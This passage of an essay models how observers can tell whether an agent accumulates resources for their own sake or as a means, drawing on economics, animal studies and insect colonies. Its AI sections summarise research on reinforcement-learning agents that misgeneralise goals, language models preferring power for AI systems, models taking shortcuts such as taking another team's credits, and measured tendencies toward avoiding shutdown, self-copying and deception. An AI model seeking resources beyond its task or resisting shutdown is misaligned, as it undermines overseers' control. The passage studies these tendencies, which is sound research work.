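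A better approach is to see whether the agent will do something new to get the resource, since a new action can't be a habit. *On the origin of the reward function* describes a standard experiment in which rats repeatedly see a visual cue followed by food. They then get a lever that produces the cue but no food, and they press it again and again. Pressing the lever isn't an old habit, but according to the review, we shouldn't conclude that the rats now value the cue itself, since they still associate it with food. An experimenter could reduce this doubt by making the food unattractive before introducing the lever.

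The same method should work on an endowment. After the pipeline opens, an observer could block the usual way of reinvesting and offer an unfamiliar one that takes work to learn. The table assumes that everyone knows wells are useless and has no other use for the money.

| What changes after the pipeline opens | Directors who want only wells | Staff acting from habit | Managers who want a large fund |
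|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and reinvesting is effortless | May continue or stop | Continue | Continue |
| Reinvesting becomes laborious | Stop | Continue for a while | Continue if the growth is worth the work |
| The old method closes and a laborious new one opens | Ignore it | Stop, or keep trying the old method | Learn the new method |

### Collecting more keys than there are chests

AI researchers have produced a similar situation in software. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of trained agents that stayed competent in a new environment but pursued a different goal from the one their training had rewarded. One experiment used a maze of keys and chests, an idea Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent picks up any key it reaches, and each chest it opens uses up one key. It earns a reward only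 for opening chests.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Its average reward was much lower than in the training mazes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret (2025)* uses versions of this maze with different numbers of keys and chests. With three keys and ten chests, every key opens another chest, so its shadow price is one chest. An agent that also valued keys for themselves might collect them a little too early, but it would behave much like one that valued only chests. With ten keys and three chests, the shadow price falls to zero after the third key. An agent that values only chests then ignores the other seven keys, while one that values keys for themselves makes long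 detours to get them.

Langosco and colleagues say their agent learned to collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it received rewards. They say other goals could also explain the behavior in their experiments.

The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the screen displayed in the top right corner. This counts against the idea that it valued having keys, since it already had these. It may have learned to move toward anything that looked like a key, which would be closer to habit. Its training also never required it to work out whether it had enough keys, because there had always been more chests than keys. The researchers did not train it further on the test mazes, so, like the rats that had not tasted the sugar again, it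 had no chance to learn that the situation had changed.

It may not even be possible to say what such an agent values. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. One part of the agent chose actions, and another estimated how good each situation was. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, even though its estimates were highest just before the wall. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it, so a few mazes with spare keys might have had a similar effect on the key collector.

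*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that the agent in the useless-key experiment described earlier picked up the key in 17% of runs after the researchers removed the door. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with about half for an agent with no preference. The key therefore seems to have attracted the agent mainly when collecting it took little extra effort. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

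### Language models and resources they no longer need

Researchers can also ask language models about their preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), tested whether models value some situations because of what they lead to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible results, and asked models to choose between them in pairs. Suppose the good result has a value of 1 and the bad one 0, and the first situation leads to the good result 70% of the time and the second 20%. A model that values both situations purely as means should value them at 0.7 and 0.2.

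Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so a flexible formula alone doesn't explain it. But a model can value money for what it usually brings and still want it after that link breaks. To test for this, researchers would have to tell the model that the money no longer led to anything good and ask again. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models moderately preferred outcomes that gave AI systems non-coercive power, but this doesn't show why they preferred them.

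In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task offered a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. In two versions the rules permitted the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one of them. Models took the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless. The reported rates imply that they took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in one when it didn't.

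This is good evidence that the models used the shortcuts mainly as means. It is weaker evidence about accumulation, because only some of the shortcuts involved acquiring resources. The shortcuts had also been useless from the start of the task, so the models had not already been pursuing them and had nothing to abandon.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied that harder case. They looked for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent goal. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund meant to reduce carbon emissions. The agents had instructions to pursue profit until the fund was large enough, then sell their high-emission stocks and buy cleaner ones.

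The longer the agents had pursued profit, the worse they were at switching back. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs and had only slight trouble selling old ones. Across models, failing to sell old stocks was a bigger problem than buying the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely clean stocks but kept more of its old holdings the longer it had pursued profit.

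Arike and colleagues found some evidence that Haiku may have been continuing the pattern of its earlier replies, a simpler explanation than attachment to its wealth. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, the agents did worse as the record of strings grew longer. A single message of the same length, made of one repeated token, did much less harm. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

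In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and reversed the goals, so that agents cut emissions first and then pursued profit. The newer models consistently recognized when to switch, although some still pursued the new goal poorly. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had failed to switch properly. When they took over after the longer version of the test, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones.

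These results make attachment to wealth an unlikely explanation. The models held on to stocks that another model had bought to cut emissions rather than to make money. Some of the failures may have been misunderstandings. In a related test, GPT-5-mini corrected its portfolio consistently only when the instructions stated that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examines whether a model becomes more inclined to seek power or resources during training. The study gave successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, which learned partly through rewards for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, 76 prompts about behavior such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. An AI judge found such tendencies in 25% of replies before both the reward-based stage and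 an earlier training stage, 46% early in the reward-based stage, and 12% by its end. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of replies on average, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The prompts also don't test whether the model would keep seeking resources after it had no use for them.

### When only one of several goals fails

All these tests are easier to interpret when the agent has a single goal. If the well foundation's directors would be almost as happy to build clinics, the pipeline gives them little reason to stop accumulating resources. They may not even have decided what to build.

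Suppose an agent is saving money for whichever of several projects turns out best in year 50. It assumes the projects' values per unit of money are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With n projects, the best has an expected value of n/(n + 1) per unit of money.

| Projects to choose from | Expected value of the best | After one project fails | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
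| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 1% |

Directors with ten projects in mind would work almost as hard for money after losing one, even though they want it only as a means. Suppose 60% of agents that value resources only as means have another use for them and so keep accumulating, while agents that value resources for themselves always do. Seeing an agent continue then multiplies the odds that it values resources for themselves by only 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7. Stopping is much stronger evidence that the agent valued them as means.

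Experiments with rats avoid the problem by giving each action its own reward. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats could press two levers that had earned them different foods. After eating their fill of one food, they pressed the lever for that food less than the other. Money is more like a single lever that produces both foods, because a rat that had eaten enough of one would still have reason to press it.

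An observer who doesn't know the agent's other goals could wait for a law that blocks all spending, but may get an earlier clue from the agent's specialized assets. If the directors own drilling rigs, they might sell them after the pipeline opens and put the money into something more flexible. The managers would sell their rigs too if they expected the price to fall. But if a buyer guaranteed both endowments the same return on their rigs for ten years, only the directors would have a reason to give up some of that return for money they could spend on clinics sooner.

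## Responses to the threat of expropriation

Suppose a government is considering a law to confiscate large endowments. Unlike in the pipeline case, wells are still worth digging, but the well foundation's directors may lose the money to pay for them. They can escape the threat by digging now, since the government can't take back money already spent on wells. The growth fund's managers can't escape by spending, because they want the money itself. They can only defend the fund, hide it or move it.

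The threat also meets the earlier requirement for a good test. It reduces the stock both endowments can expect to hold later, but doesn't change how many wells the directors could dig today.

### When it pays to spend early

The hazard, h, is the chance per year that an agent loses its stock. Suppose that a seizure takes everything and that the directors count every well equally. A unit they spend today pays for one well. If they keep it for a year, it grows to 1.05 units with probability 1 − h and is otherwise gone, so they expect 1.05(1 − h) wells. Waiting is better if

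1.05(1 − h) > 1, which means h < 1 − 1/1.05 ≈ 4.8%.

The directors face the same comparison every year, so if the hazard stays constant they either wait until year 50 or spend the whole fund on wells immediately. With 100 units, digging immediately gives them 100 wells. Waiting gives them 250 on average at a hazard of 3%, but only about 6 at a hazard of 10%. Faster growth raises the threshold below which waiting gives them more wells on average. If the fund grew by 10% a year, the threshold would be 9.1%.

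When the threat of expropriation is below the threshold, both endowments reinvest everything, so an observer can't infer motive from a fund's continued growth. Above the threshold, only the directors dig.

More cautious directors start digging sooner. Suppose they value each doubling of the number of wells equally, and can dig only now or in ten years. At a hazard of 3%, they would dig 68 wells now and keep 32 units to spend later if the fund survives. Spending part of a fund under a mild threat can therefore reveal an instrumental motive, but only if the agent dislikes risk.

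### The price of protection

Agents can also pay to remove a threat, for example by hiring guards or lawyers. Suppose each endowment has 100 units, the directors plan to dig in ten years, and the managers care about the size of their fund then. Someone offers each endowment complete protection for those ten years for a single fee, paid from its fund today.

If the managers pay a fee of p, they will have (100 − p) × 1.05¹⁰ units in ten years. If they refuse, they can expect 100 × 1.05¹⁰ × (1 − h)¹⁰. Growth affects both sides equally, so it cancels, and the most they would pay is

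p = 100 × [1 − (1 − h)¹⁰].

At a hazard of 3%, the fund has a 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% chance of surviving, and they would pay up to 26 units. At 10%, the chance is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, and they would pay up to 65.

The directors compare protection with the better of two alternatives. At a hazard of 3%, waiting without protection gives them 100 × 1.05¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 120 wells on average. This is better than digging 100 now, so they would pay the same 26 units as the managers. At 10%, waiting would give them only 57, so without protection they would dig now. They would then pay for protection only if it left them with at least 100 wells:

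(100 − p) × 1.05¹⁰ ≥ 100, which means p ≤ 100 × (1 − 1/1.05¹⁰) ≈ 39.

| Yearly hazard | Wells expected from waiting without protection | Most the managers would pay | Most the directors would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 147 | 10 | 10 |
| 3% | 120 | 26 | 26 |
| 4.8% | 100 | 39 | 39 |
| 10% | 57 | 65 | 39 |
| 20% | 17 | 89 | 39 |

The directors' limit stays at 39 however high the hazard goes, because the fee only has to buy them the growth they would give up by digging now. An observer can therefore use this limit without knowing how dangerous the agent thinks the threat is. Directors who paid more than 39 units would be certain to end up with fewer than the 100 wells they could have secured by digging now, so they would refuse such a fee whatever they believed about the hazard and however much they disliked risk. A fee below 39 is less informative, since both kinds of agent might pay it.

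The test works poorly when the spending date is far away. With 50 years left and a hazard of 10%, the managers would give up as many as 99.5 units and the directors as many as 91, because digging now would mean forgoing most of the wells (a unit's shadow price is 11.5 wells).

The fee can also measure a strong attachment to the fund. At a hazard of 10%, directors who value a unit still in the fund after ten years at one and a half wells would pay up to 59 units. If they valued it at half a well, their limit would stay at 39.

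### Using up what the owner will lose

The researcher Carl Shulman applied the same reasoning to civilizations that settle distant star systems. A civilization might prefer to extract a system's energy over trillions of years, because lower temperatures would let it do more computation. Shulman remarked that if defending the system interfered with this plan, the settlers could at least use up their resources quickly on computation. They would get less out of the resources than they had hoped, but would leave little for attackers to take.

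According to the American Economic Association's *Animal sacrifice* (2017), Chinese peasants had to sell their draft animals to collectives at low prices during the collectivization of 1955 to 1957, and many slaughtered them instead to keep the meat and hide. Chen and Lan (2017), in *There Will Be Killing*, compared 1,600 counties that began collectivization in different years, which helps separate its effect from nationwide changes. They estimate that collectivization caused the deaths of 12 to 15% of the animals, or 7.4 to 9.5 million. Grain output fell by 7%, partly because farmers had fewer draft animals.

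This is close to what the directors do when they dig early, but it doesn't prove that the peasants had valued their animals only as means. A peasant who was proud of owning an ox might still prefer a meal to nothing once the collective was sure to take it. The managers could behave the same way if they cared even slightly about wells. If they valued a well a tenth as much as a unit still in the fund after ten years, they would keep the fund at a hazard of 10% but dig at a hazard above about 24%. A threat is therefore most informative when it is serious but the agent still has a fair chance of keeping its stock.

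### Oil and forests

Natural resources offer more evidence, because their owners must decide how quickly to use them. In 1975, the economist Ngo Van Long showed that an owner should extract a resource faster at first if a government might nationalize it at an unknown date, since anything still in the ground may be lost. In a simple version, pumping oil costs nothing, the interest rate is 4%, and a 1% rise in the price of oil reduces demand by about 2%. A company that controls the supply then pumps 8% of its remaining oil a year if its oil is safe, and 28% if it faces a 10% annual hazard of nationalization.

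A company that pumps its oil and puts the money in a foreign bank has moved its wealth somewhere safer without spending it. Shareholders who want to be rich for its own sake would approve of this as readily as shareholders who are saving for something else. Fast extraction shows that an owner takes the threat seriously, but an observer has to see what the owner does with the money to learn why the owner wanted the oil.

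The threat of expropriation can speed up or slow down extraction. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, point out that insecure ownership makes leaving a resource untouched less attractive, but also discourages owners from buying the equipment they need to extract it. The first effect should dominate in forests, because people can cut down trees with little equipment. The second may dominate for oil, which requires wells, pumps and pipelines that a government could also seize.

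To test this, Bohn and Deacon built an index of how secure ownership was in each country. They based it on the type of government and events such as revolutions, weighted by how well these predicted investment in the whole economy. An increase of one standard deviation in security went with 46% more drilling and 25% more oil production relative to known reserves. Forests, by contrast, were used less where ownership was more secure. In 71 countries, the same increase in security went with forest cover shrinking less, or growing more, by about 2.3 percentage points between 1980 and 1985.

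These estimates mostly compare different countries, which may also differ in ways the index doesn't measure. Within a single country, a new threat may have a different effect because the pumps are already installed. When Bohn and Deacon analyzed 25 countries separately, production rose significantly with risk in Iran, Iraq and Oman, but fell significantly in four others. *Oil at risk* (Merrill and Orlando, 2020) found that oil producers in the Middle East and North Africa increased production in response to political violence.

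The same complication affects the well foundation. If it already owns drilling rigs, a threat gives the directors reason to use them immediately. If they would first have to buy rigs that the government could seize before they had dug much, they might dig less than they would without the threat. An observer who expected every instrumental accumulator to rush would then wrongly conclude that the directors value the foundation's resources as ends.

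### Farmers who may lose their land

Farmers in southern Ghana face a choice much like the directors'. They restore the soil by leaving a plot fallow, or unplanted, for several years. A longer fallow gives a better harvest but puts the land at risk, because a farmer can lose a plot while it is fallow and almost never loses one that is growing crops.

*The Profits of Power* (Goldstein and Udry, 2008) followed farmers in the Akwapim area for two years, with interviews of 60 married couples in each of four village clusters. Most of the land belongs to extended families whose leaders decide who may farm it, so people who hold a local office, such as family head or chief's spokesman, have a stronger claim. Goldstein and Udry used how long farmers had held their plots to estimate the yearly risk of losing a plot while it lies fallow. The risk was about 20% for male office holders on their own family's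 land, and over 40% for women without an office on other land. Even at 20%, a farmer has only a 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% chance of keeping a plot through a four-year fallow.

Farmers with more secure land left it fallow longer. Office holders left plots fallow for almost two years longer than other people in the same household. Goldstein and Udry also compared plots that the same person farmed. Office holders left their own family's land fallow over two years longer than their other plots, so differences in wealth or farming skill are unlikely to explain the longer fallows. The median fallow was four years, while soil scientists recommend six to eight. By a rough estimate, evening out fallow times within each household would raise average farm profits from 240,000 to about 300,000 cedis.

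This is strong evidence that people cut a profitable wait short when they might lose what they are waiting for. It is weaker evidence about why they want the land. Planting a plot produces food, but it also protects the farmer's claim to the land, so someone who wanted to hold as much land as possible for its own sake would also have reason to plant early.

In *Hazards of Expropriation*, Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002) separated long-term investment in land from ordinary use, using a survey of 727 farm households in 31 Chinese villages where local leaders periodically reassigned plots. The typical plot had an 11% chance of changing hands each year. Organic fertilizer improves the soil for four or five years, while chemical fertilizer helps only the current crop. Where the hazard was higher, farmers used less organic fertilizer, but their use of chemical fertilizer did not clearly change. A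 10% increase in the hazard, say from 10% to 11%, was associated with about 3.7% less organic fertilizer.

Jacoby and colleagues estimated that guaranteeing farmers their plots for 15 or 30 years would raise the value of a typical plot by less than 1%, since organic fertilizer contributes little to the harvest. *Reallocating wealth* (Leight 2013) found much larger effects in rural China, where an increase in the chance of losing a plot reduced both farm inputs and output by around one standard deviation. Both studies found that insecurity discourages investment, though researchers disagree about how much harm it does. The managers would cut such investments too, so an observer should look at what an agent does with the resources it no longer invests.

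### Slow goals, foreign banks and reputations

Some goals can't be reached sooner by spending money sooner. If the foundation's directors want to observe a comet that will return in ten years, they can only protect the fund until then. At a hazard of 10%, they would therefore pay up to 65 units for protection, the same amount as the managers.

Other goals cost more when pursued early. Suppose a well costs two units instead of one if the directors dig it before the planned date, which is ten years away. Digging everything now would give them 50 wells, while waiting at a hazard of 10% would give them 57 on average, so they wait. They would start digging now only if the hazard were above about 11%. An observer who relied on the 4.8% threshold would wrongly conclude that they valued the money for itself.

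Moving wealth abroad can look like spending. Suppose the hazard is 10% and a foreign bank offers complete safety, but getting the money there costs half the fund. The managers move it, because the remaining 50 units will grow to 81 in ten years, while they can expect only 57 if they stay. The directors prefer to dig 100 wells now. Both endowments sell everything they own at home, so an observer who sees only the sales can't tell them apart. If moving the money costs only a fifth of the fund, the directors move theirs too, since they can then dig 130 wells in ten years. Both agents then move their money instead of spending it, so their response to the threat no longer reveals their motives.

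A reputation for fighting back can also make the two agents behave alike. Suppose a fund of 100 units faces a hazard of 10%, and a court battle costing 50 units would make it safe for ten years. The managers fight, while the directors would rather dig wells. But if each endowment has a second, equal fund under the same threat, and winning one battle would deter attacks on both, the directors fight too. They pay 50 units, keep 150 and can dig 244 wells in ten years, compared with 200 if they dig now. They might exaggerate their attachment to the money in public, although attackers might not bother to threaten them if they knew the directors would otherwise spend it all. An observer could learn more from a battle that protects only one fund, because the directors would have no reason to fight it.

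## Planning horizons and the date when spending begins

The well foundation's directors plan to dig wells in year 50, so an observer might hope to see them preparing even when nobody threatens their money. Unlike the growth fund's managers, they need to know where the water is and to have assets that they can turn into wells by then.

### Getting ready

Agents leave much of their preparation until late. Suppose a groundwater survey costs 5 units and lets each remaining unit pay for 1.25 wells instead of one. If the directors order the survey in year 50, they can dig 1.25 × 1,142 ≈ 1,427 wells. If they order it in year 0, they also lose the growth on those 5 units and can dig only 1,362, so they wait until year 50.

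A longer survey reveals more. If the surveyors have to follow the water table for 20 years, the directors must start by year 30 to dig in year 50. Strictly speaking, year 30 is then their spending date, because the survey uses up money for the sake of wells. But it uses only 5 of their 432 units, so the observer learns their motive while nearly all the stock is still growing.

The directors also need resources they can use at the right time. Suppose a bank offers a bond that earns 6% a year but can't be sold or borrowed against until year 60. The managers like it because they count a locked bond as part of the fund. The directors refuse it because it can't pay for any wells by year 50. If an observer offered bonds with different lock periods, the directors would accept every bond that unlocked by year 50 and refuse every one that unlocked later. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument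 that the two agents can act alike, since a lock changes how many wells a unit can pay for. Managers might also refuse long locks if they expected to need cash to defend the fund, but they would have no reason to choose year 50 as the cutoff.

### The turnpike

Directors with a long time horizon may do better to hold shares than things that suit their goal, such as drilling rigs. Suppose they start with 100 units' worth of rigs and will need rigs again at the end. Renting out rigs earns 2% a year and shares earn 5%, but each exchange of one for the other loses 10% of the value. Over five years, keeping the rigs leaves the directors with 110 units' worth, while selling them for shares and buying rigs back at the end leaves 103. Over 50 years, keeping the rigs leaves 269 and selling them leaves 929. Selling is the better choice whenever the directors have more than about seven years.

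So the directors own no rigs for most of the 50 years. A foundation that wants hospitals would hold the same shares, and so would the managers.

The economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described this pattern for whole economies in 1958. They compared it to driving on a turnpike, or highway. The best route between two nearby towns may avoid the highway, but on a long journey the best route uses it, even if getting on and off adds some distance. Similarly, an economy with a long enough plan should spend most of its time near the mix of capital that grows fastest, whatever mix it starts with or needs at the end. Economists call this the turnpike property.

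### Investors with distant end dates

The turnpike property also applies to investment under risk. As shown earlier, two agents invest alike if they value the final stock by the same function. Portfolio turnpike theorems show that they still invest alike if their functions differ a good deal, as long as the functions become similar at high wealth and the end is far away.

The theorems compare each investor with one whose utility is either a power of wealth, xᵖ/p with p below 1, or the logarithm of wealth, which corresponds to p = 0. If investment opportunities stay constant, an investor with such a utility keeps the same fraction of wealth in shares at every level of wealth. According to *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011), the subject began in 1968 with Mossin's study of a simple family of utility functions.

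In one simple member of that family, cash earns 5% a year, and shares earn an average of 3 percentage points more, with a volatility of 20%. Managers who value the final fund by its logarithm keep 75% of the fund in shares. The directors must pay 50 units to close the foundation in the last year, and they value whatever is left for wells by its logarithm. They do best by setting aside enough cash to grow into 50 units and investing 75% of the rest in shares. The table shows how much each group holds in shares when it has 100 units.

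| Years left | Cash set aside for closing | Directors' shares | Managers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6 | 39 | 75 |
| 10 | 30.7 | 52 | 75 |
| 25 | 14.8 | 64 | 75 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 72 | 75 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 75 | 75 |

An observer could immediately tell the two kinds of agent apart with a year left, but with 50 years left the difference is 3 units, which ordinary errors of judgment could easily hide.

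Guasoni and colleagues prove that something like this happens in much more realistic markets, where interest rates and expected returns vary over time and investors can't insure against every risk. Take any fixed early period, such as the first ten years. As the end date recedes, the chance that the two investors' stocks ever differ noticeably during that period shrinks to zero. Two conditions do most of the work:

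- The value that the investors place on an extra unit must become nearly the same at high wealth. If U is an investor's utility function, U′(x)/xᵖ⁻¹ must approach 1 as x grows.
- Safe investments must keep growing without limit. If cash earned nothing, the directors in the example would have to set aside 50 units however many years they had left, and the difference would never shrink.

*Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (Yamamichi, 2025) shows that how quickly the difference fades depends on the same two things: today's price of a bond that pays one unit at the end date, and how quickly the investor's utility comes to resemble a power function. The difference typically shrinks exponentially. In the example, it is exactly 37.5 units times the bond's price, so each extra year cuts it by about 5%.

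Under these theorems, patient investors can still want different portfolios. Managers who valued the fund by its square root would want 150% of it in shares, however distant the end date. An observer can therefore learn early how an agent values additional resources when it is already rich. But an agent could hold either portfolio whether it values resources for themselves or as means.

Mixed motives are even harder to identify. Guasoni and colleagues consider a retirement fund that invests for people with different attitudes to risk and maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. When the end date is distant, the manager should invest as the least risk-averse member would, whatever the weights. The same mathematics applies to directors who value the final stock partly for its wells and partly for its size. If valuing size is the less cautious motive, it determines how they invest in the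 early years, even if it carries little weight.

The theorems assume that an extra unit always adds some value, so they don't cover agents with a satiation point. As before, directors who want only one deep well can secure it with cash and then need no shares. With 50 years to go, they need to set aside only about 8.7 units of cash for a well that costs 100 units. An observer could therefore tell directors who hold 100 units from managers as early as the first year, unless the managers want a fund of exactly 100 units.

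### Spending along the way

The property can also fail for an agent that uses part of its stock every year and cares how much is left at the end. In *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model*, Bian and Zheng (2018) studied such an investor, with separate utility functions for consumption and final wealth. They found a risk-aversion threshold that depends only on the interest rate, the discount rate and how well shares reward risk. If at least one function is less risk-averse than the threshold, the investor ends up keeping a fixed fraction of wealth in shares when the horizon is long, and the less risk-averse function determines that fraction. If both are more risk-averse, there is generally no fixed fraction, although there is one if the consumption function is an exact power.

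The amount consumed usually has no turnpike. An investor with a distant end date may eventually be rich, but must consume this year, when wealth may be modest and the shape of the consumption function still matters.

Even when the property holds, it may take a very long time to show. Bian and Zheng give examples in which an investor with a very long horizon borrows to hold shares worth three times their wealth. The table shows how close the investor comes to that ratio when the interest rate is 2%.

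| Years left | If consumption is the less risk-averse motive | If final wealth is the less risk-averse motive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 2.90 | 1.75 |
| 50 | 2.99 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

In the right-hand column, the ratio first moves away from 3 as the horizon lengthens, and it is still slightly below 3 with 200 years left. An observer who treated a 100-year horizon as effectively infinite would misjudge this investor's attitude to final wealth.

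### When growth slows

So far someone has fixed the end date in advance. Often an agent can choose when to spend, and the best date depends on how fast its resources grow. Let K(t) be the stock in year t, ρ the rate at which the agent discounts later progress, and h the hazard. If a unit always pays for one well, spending everything in year t is worth

K(t) e^(−(ρ + h)t)

wells today. This rises with t as long as the stock's growth rate, K′(t)/K(t), is greater than ρ + h. An agent whose growth gradually slows should therefore start spending when

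growth rate = discount rate + hazard.

*The philanthropist's paradox*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, states this rule in words for the case without a hazard: a donor should compare the yearly growth of their money with the yearly fall in the moral value of what it does.

Suppose an endowment grows by 10% in the first year, and its growth rate shrinks by 2% of itself each year as it runs out of good investments. In year t it grows by 0.10 × 0.98ᵗ. Directors who face no hazard and discount at 1% a year wait until

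t = ln(0.10/0.01) / −ln 0.98 ≈ 114 years.

Directors who discount at 2% wait about 80 years before they start spending, and by then their stock is 49 times its original size. The more patient directors let theirs grow 80-fold, and the difference could matter if the two groups compete.

Before the spending date, an observer can only put a bound on the directors' patience. If they are still waiting in year 40, when growth has fallen to 4.5%, their discount rate and hazard must add up to less than 4.5%. Directors who discount at 1% and face a hazard of 1% also wait 80 years, so an observer who knows the date still can't tell impatience from fear of losing the fund.

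Continued waiting gradually becomes evidence of a terminal motive. Suppose the observer thinks that a terminal accumulator never spends, and that an instrumental accumulator's discount rate and hazard sum to between 0 and 10%, with every value equally likely.

| Year | Growth rate | Instrumental accumulators still waiting | Factor by which waiting multiplies the odds of a terminal motive |
|---|---|---|---|
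| 40 | 4.5% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 80 | 2.0% | 20% | 5 |
| 114 | 1.0% | 10% | 10 |

These factors depend heavily on how patient the observer assumes instrumental accumulators are. If most of them discount the future at less than 1%, a century of waiting is very weak evidence that an agent values resources for their own sake.

Laws can also delay spending. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, argues that American law strongly encourages philanthropic institutions to save, even when current needs are great. Their earnings are tax-free, so the tax exemption is worth more the longer they leave the money unspent. Other rules encourage them to exist forever. A foundation that keeps its endowment for a century may just be responding to these incentives.

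### Workers first, queens last

Some insect colonies follow nearly the same rule within a single summer. In many wasps and bumblebees, a queen founds a colony in spring, and the colony dies in autumn. Only the young queens and males it has produced can carry on its line. Workers help raise more of these queens and males, so they correspond to invested resources.

In 1976, Macevicz and Oster worked out which schedule produces the most queens and males by the end of the season. If the season's length is fixed, the colony should raise only workers at first, then switch abruptly to raising only queens and males about one generation before the end.

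The date depends on a worker's shadow price, which is the number of queens or males that one more worker would add. If each worker can help raise b offspring a day and τ days are left, a new worker can raise bτ queens or males, while raising a queen or male directly adds one. Workers are the better choice until bτ = 1, which happens 1/b days before the end. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* derives the same date for colonies in which workers and reproductive insects die at about the same rate and one party controls the colony.

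For example, suppose a season lasts 100 days, each worker helps raise one offspring every 20 days, and no insects die. The founding queen can count as the first worker, as in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*.

| Day of the switch | Workers by then | Queens and males by day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 30 |
| 70 | 33 | 50 |
| 80 | 55 | 55 |
| 95 | 116 | 29 |

If the queen and the workers share control, the switch comes earlier. When the queen has mated only once, it comes 1.5/b days before the end, or on day 70 in this example.

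In *How competition between overlapping generations can influence optimal egg-laying strategies*, the queen's best schedule is to lay eggs in separate broods, but the number of workers still grows and then declines, as it does in colonies observed in the field.

Nothing in the first 80 days would show an observer that the colony will ever raise a queen, because a colony that natural selection had shaped to produce as many workers as possible would look the same. Biologists know that queens will come because they have watched other colonies reach autumn. Someone watching a single foundation, with no earlier ones to compare it with, has no such evidence.

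### Waiting for a colder universe

The longest wait that anyone has seriously proposed is for the universe to cool down. Shulman's star-settling civilization had a reason to wait for this, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature. According to the aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer dormancy of some animals, advanced civilizations may already be waiting, which would explain why we don't see them.

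As the universe expands, its background radiation could cool for more than a trillion years, until a unit of energy could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now.

But under the spending-date rule, only a very patient and secure civilization would wait. The background currently cools by about seven billionths of a percent a year, so the amount of computation a unit of energy can support grows at the same rate. Waiting is worthwhile only if the discount rate and the yearly hazard add up to less than that, so even a hazard of one in ten billion a year would be too high.

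The physics is open to question too. The argument assumes that the civilization has to release its waste heat into the background radiation. Large black holes are already far colder than that radiation, so a civilization that could use one to absorb its heat would have much less reason to wait. Computation that erases no information also avoids the minimum energy use that applies to erasing a bit.

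An aestivating civilization would also want to stop stars from burning fuel while it waited, and astronomers might be able to see that. But a civilization that valued energy for its own sake would do the same, so this observation would not distinguish the two.

### When waiting is always better

Eventually the universe stops getting colder, and the civilization can start computing. The hardest case is an instrumental accumulator that always gains by waiting. John Pollock's 1983 example, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), is a bottle of EverBetter Wine that improves forever. Whatever day its owner picks to drink it, the next day would be better, so an owner who always waits never drinks it.

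The well foundation faces the same problem if it has no deadline, no hazard and no discount rate, and its fund grows by 5% a year forever. Digging in year n gives 100 × 1.05ⁿ wells, so waiting another year always gives more, but never digging gives none. The directors can't work back from the last year as they did before, because there isn't one. *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (Landesman 1995) describes this as a dilemma for altruists who face an endless series of better options and no best one. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) calls the general problem "discontinuity at infinity", where each choice in a sequence looks reasonable but the whole sequence leads to a much worse result than the choices along the way suggested.

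*The philanthropist's paradox* suggests two escapes. The donor may eventually have enough money to solve every problem in the world, or the universe may be about to end. These remove the problem by giving the donor a satiation point or a deadline. Slowing growth can also make the problem harmless. If the growth rate starts at 10% and falls by 2% of its value each year, a fund of 100 units approaches 13,150 units but never reaches them. Perfectly patient directors still have no best year to dig, but if they dig in year 300, they get about 99% of the most they could ever get.

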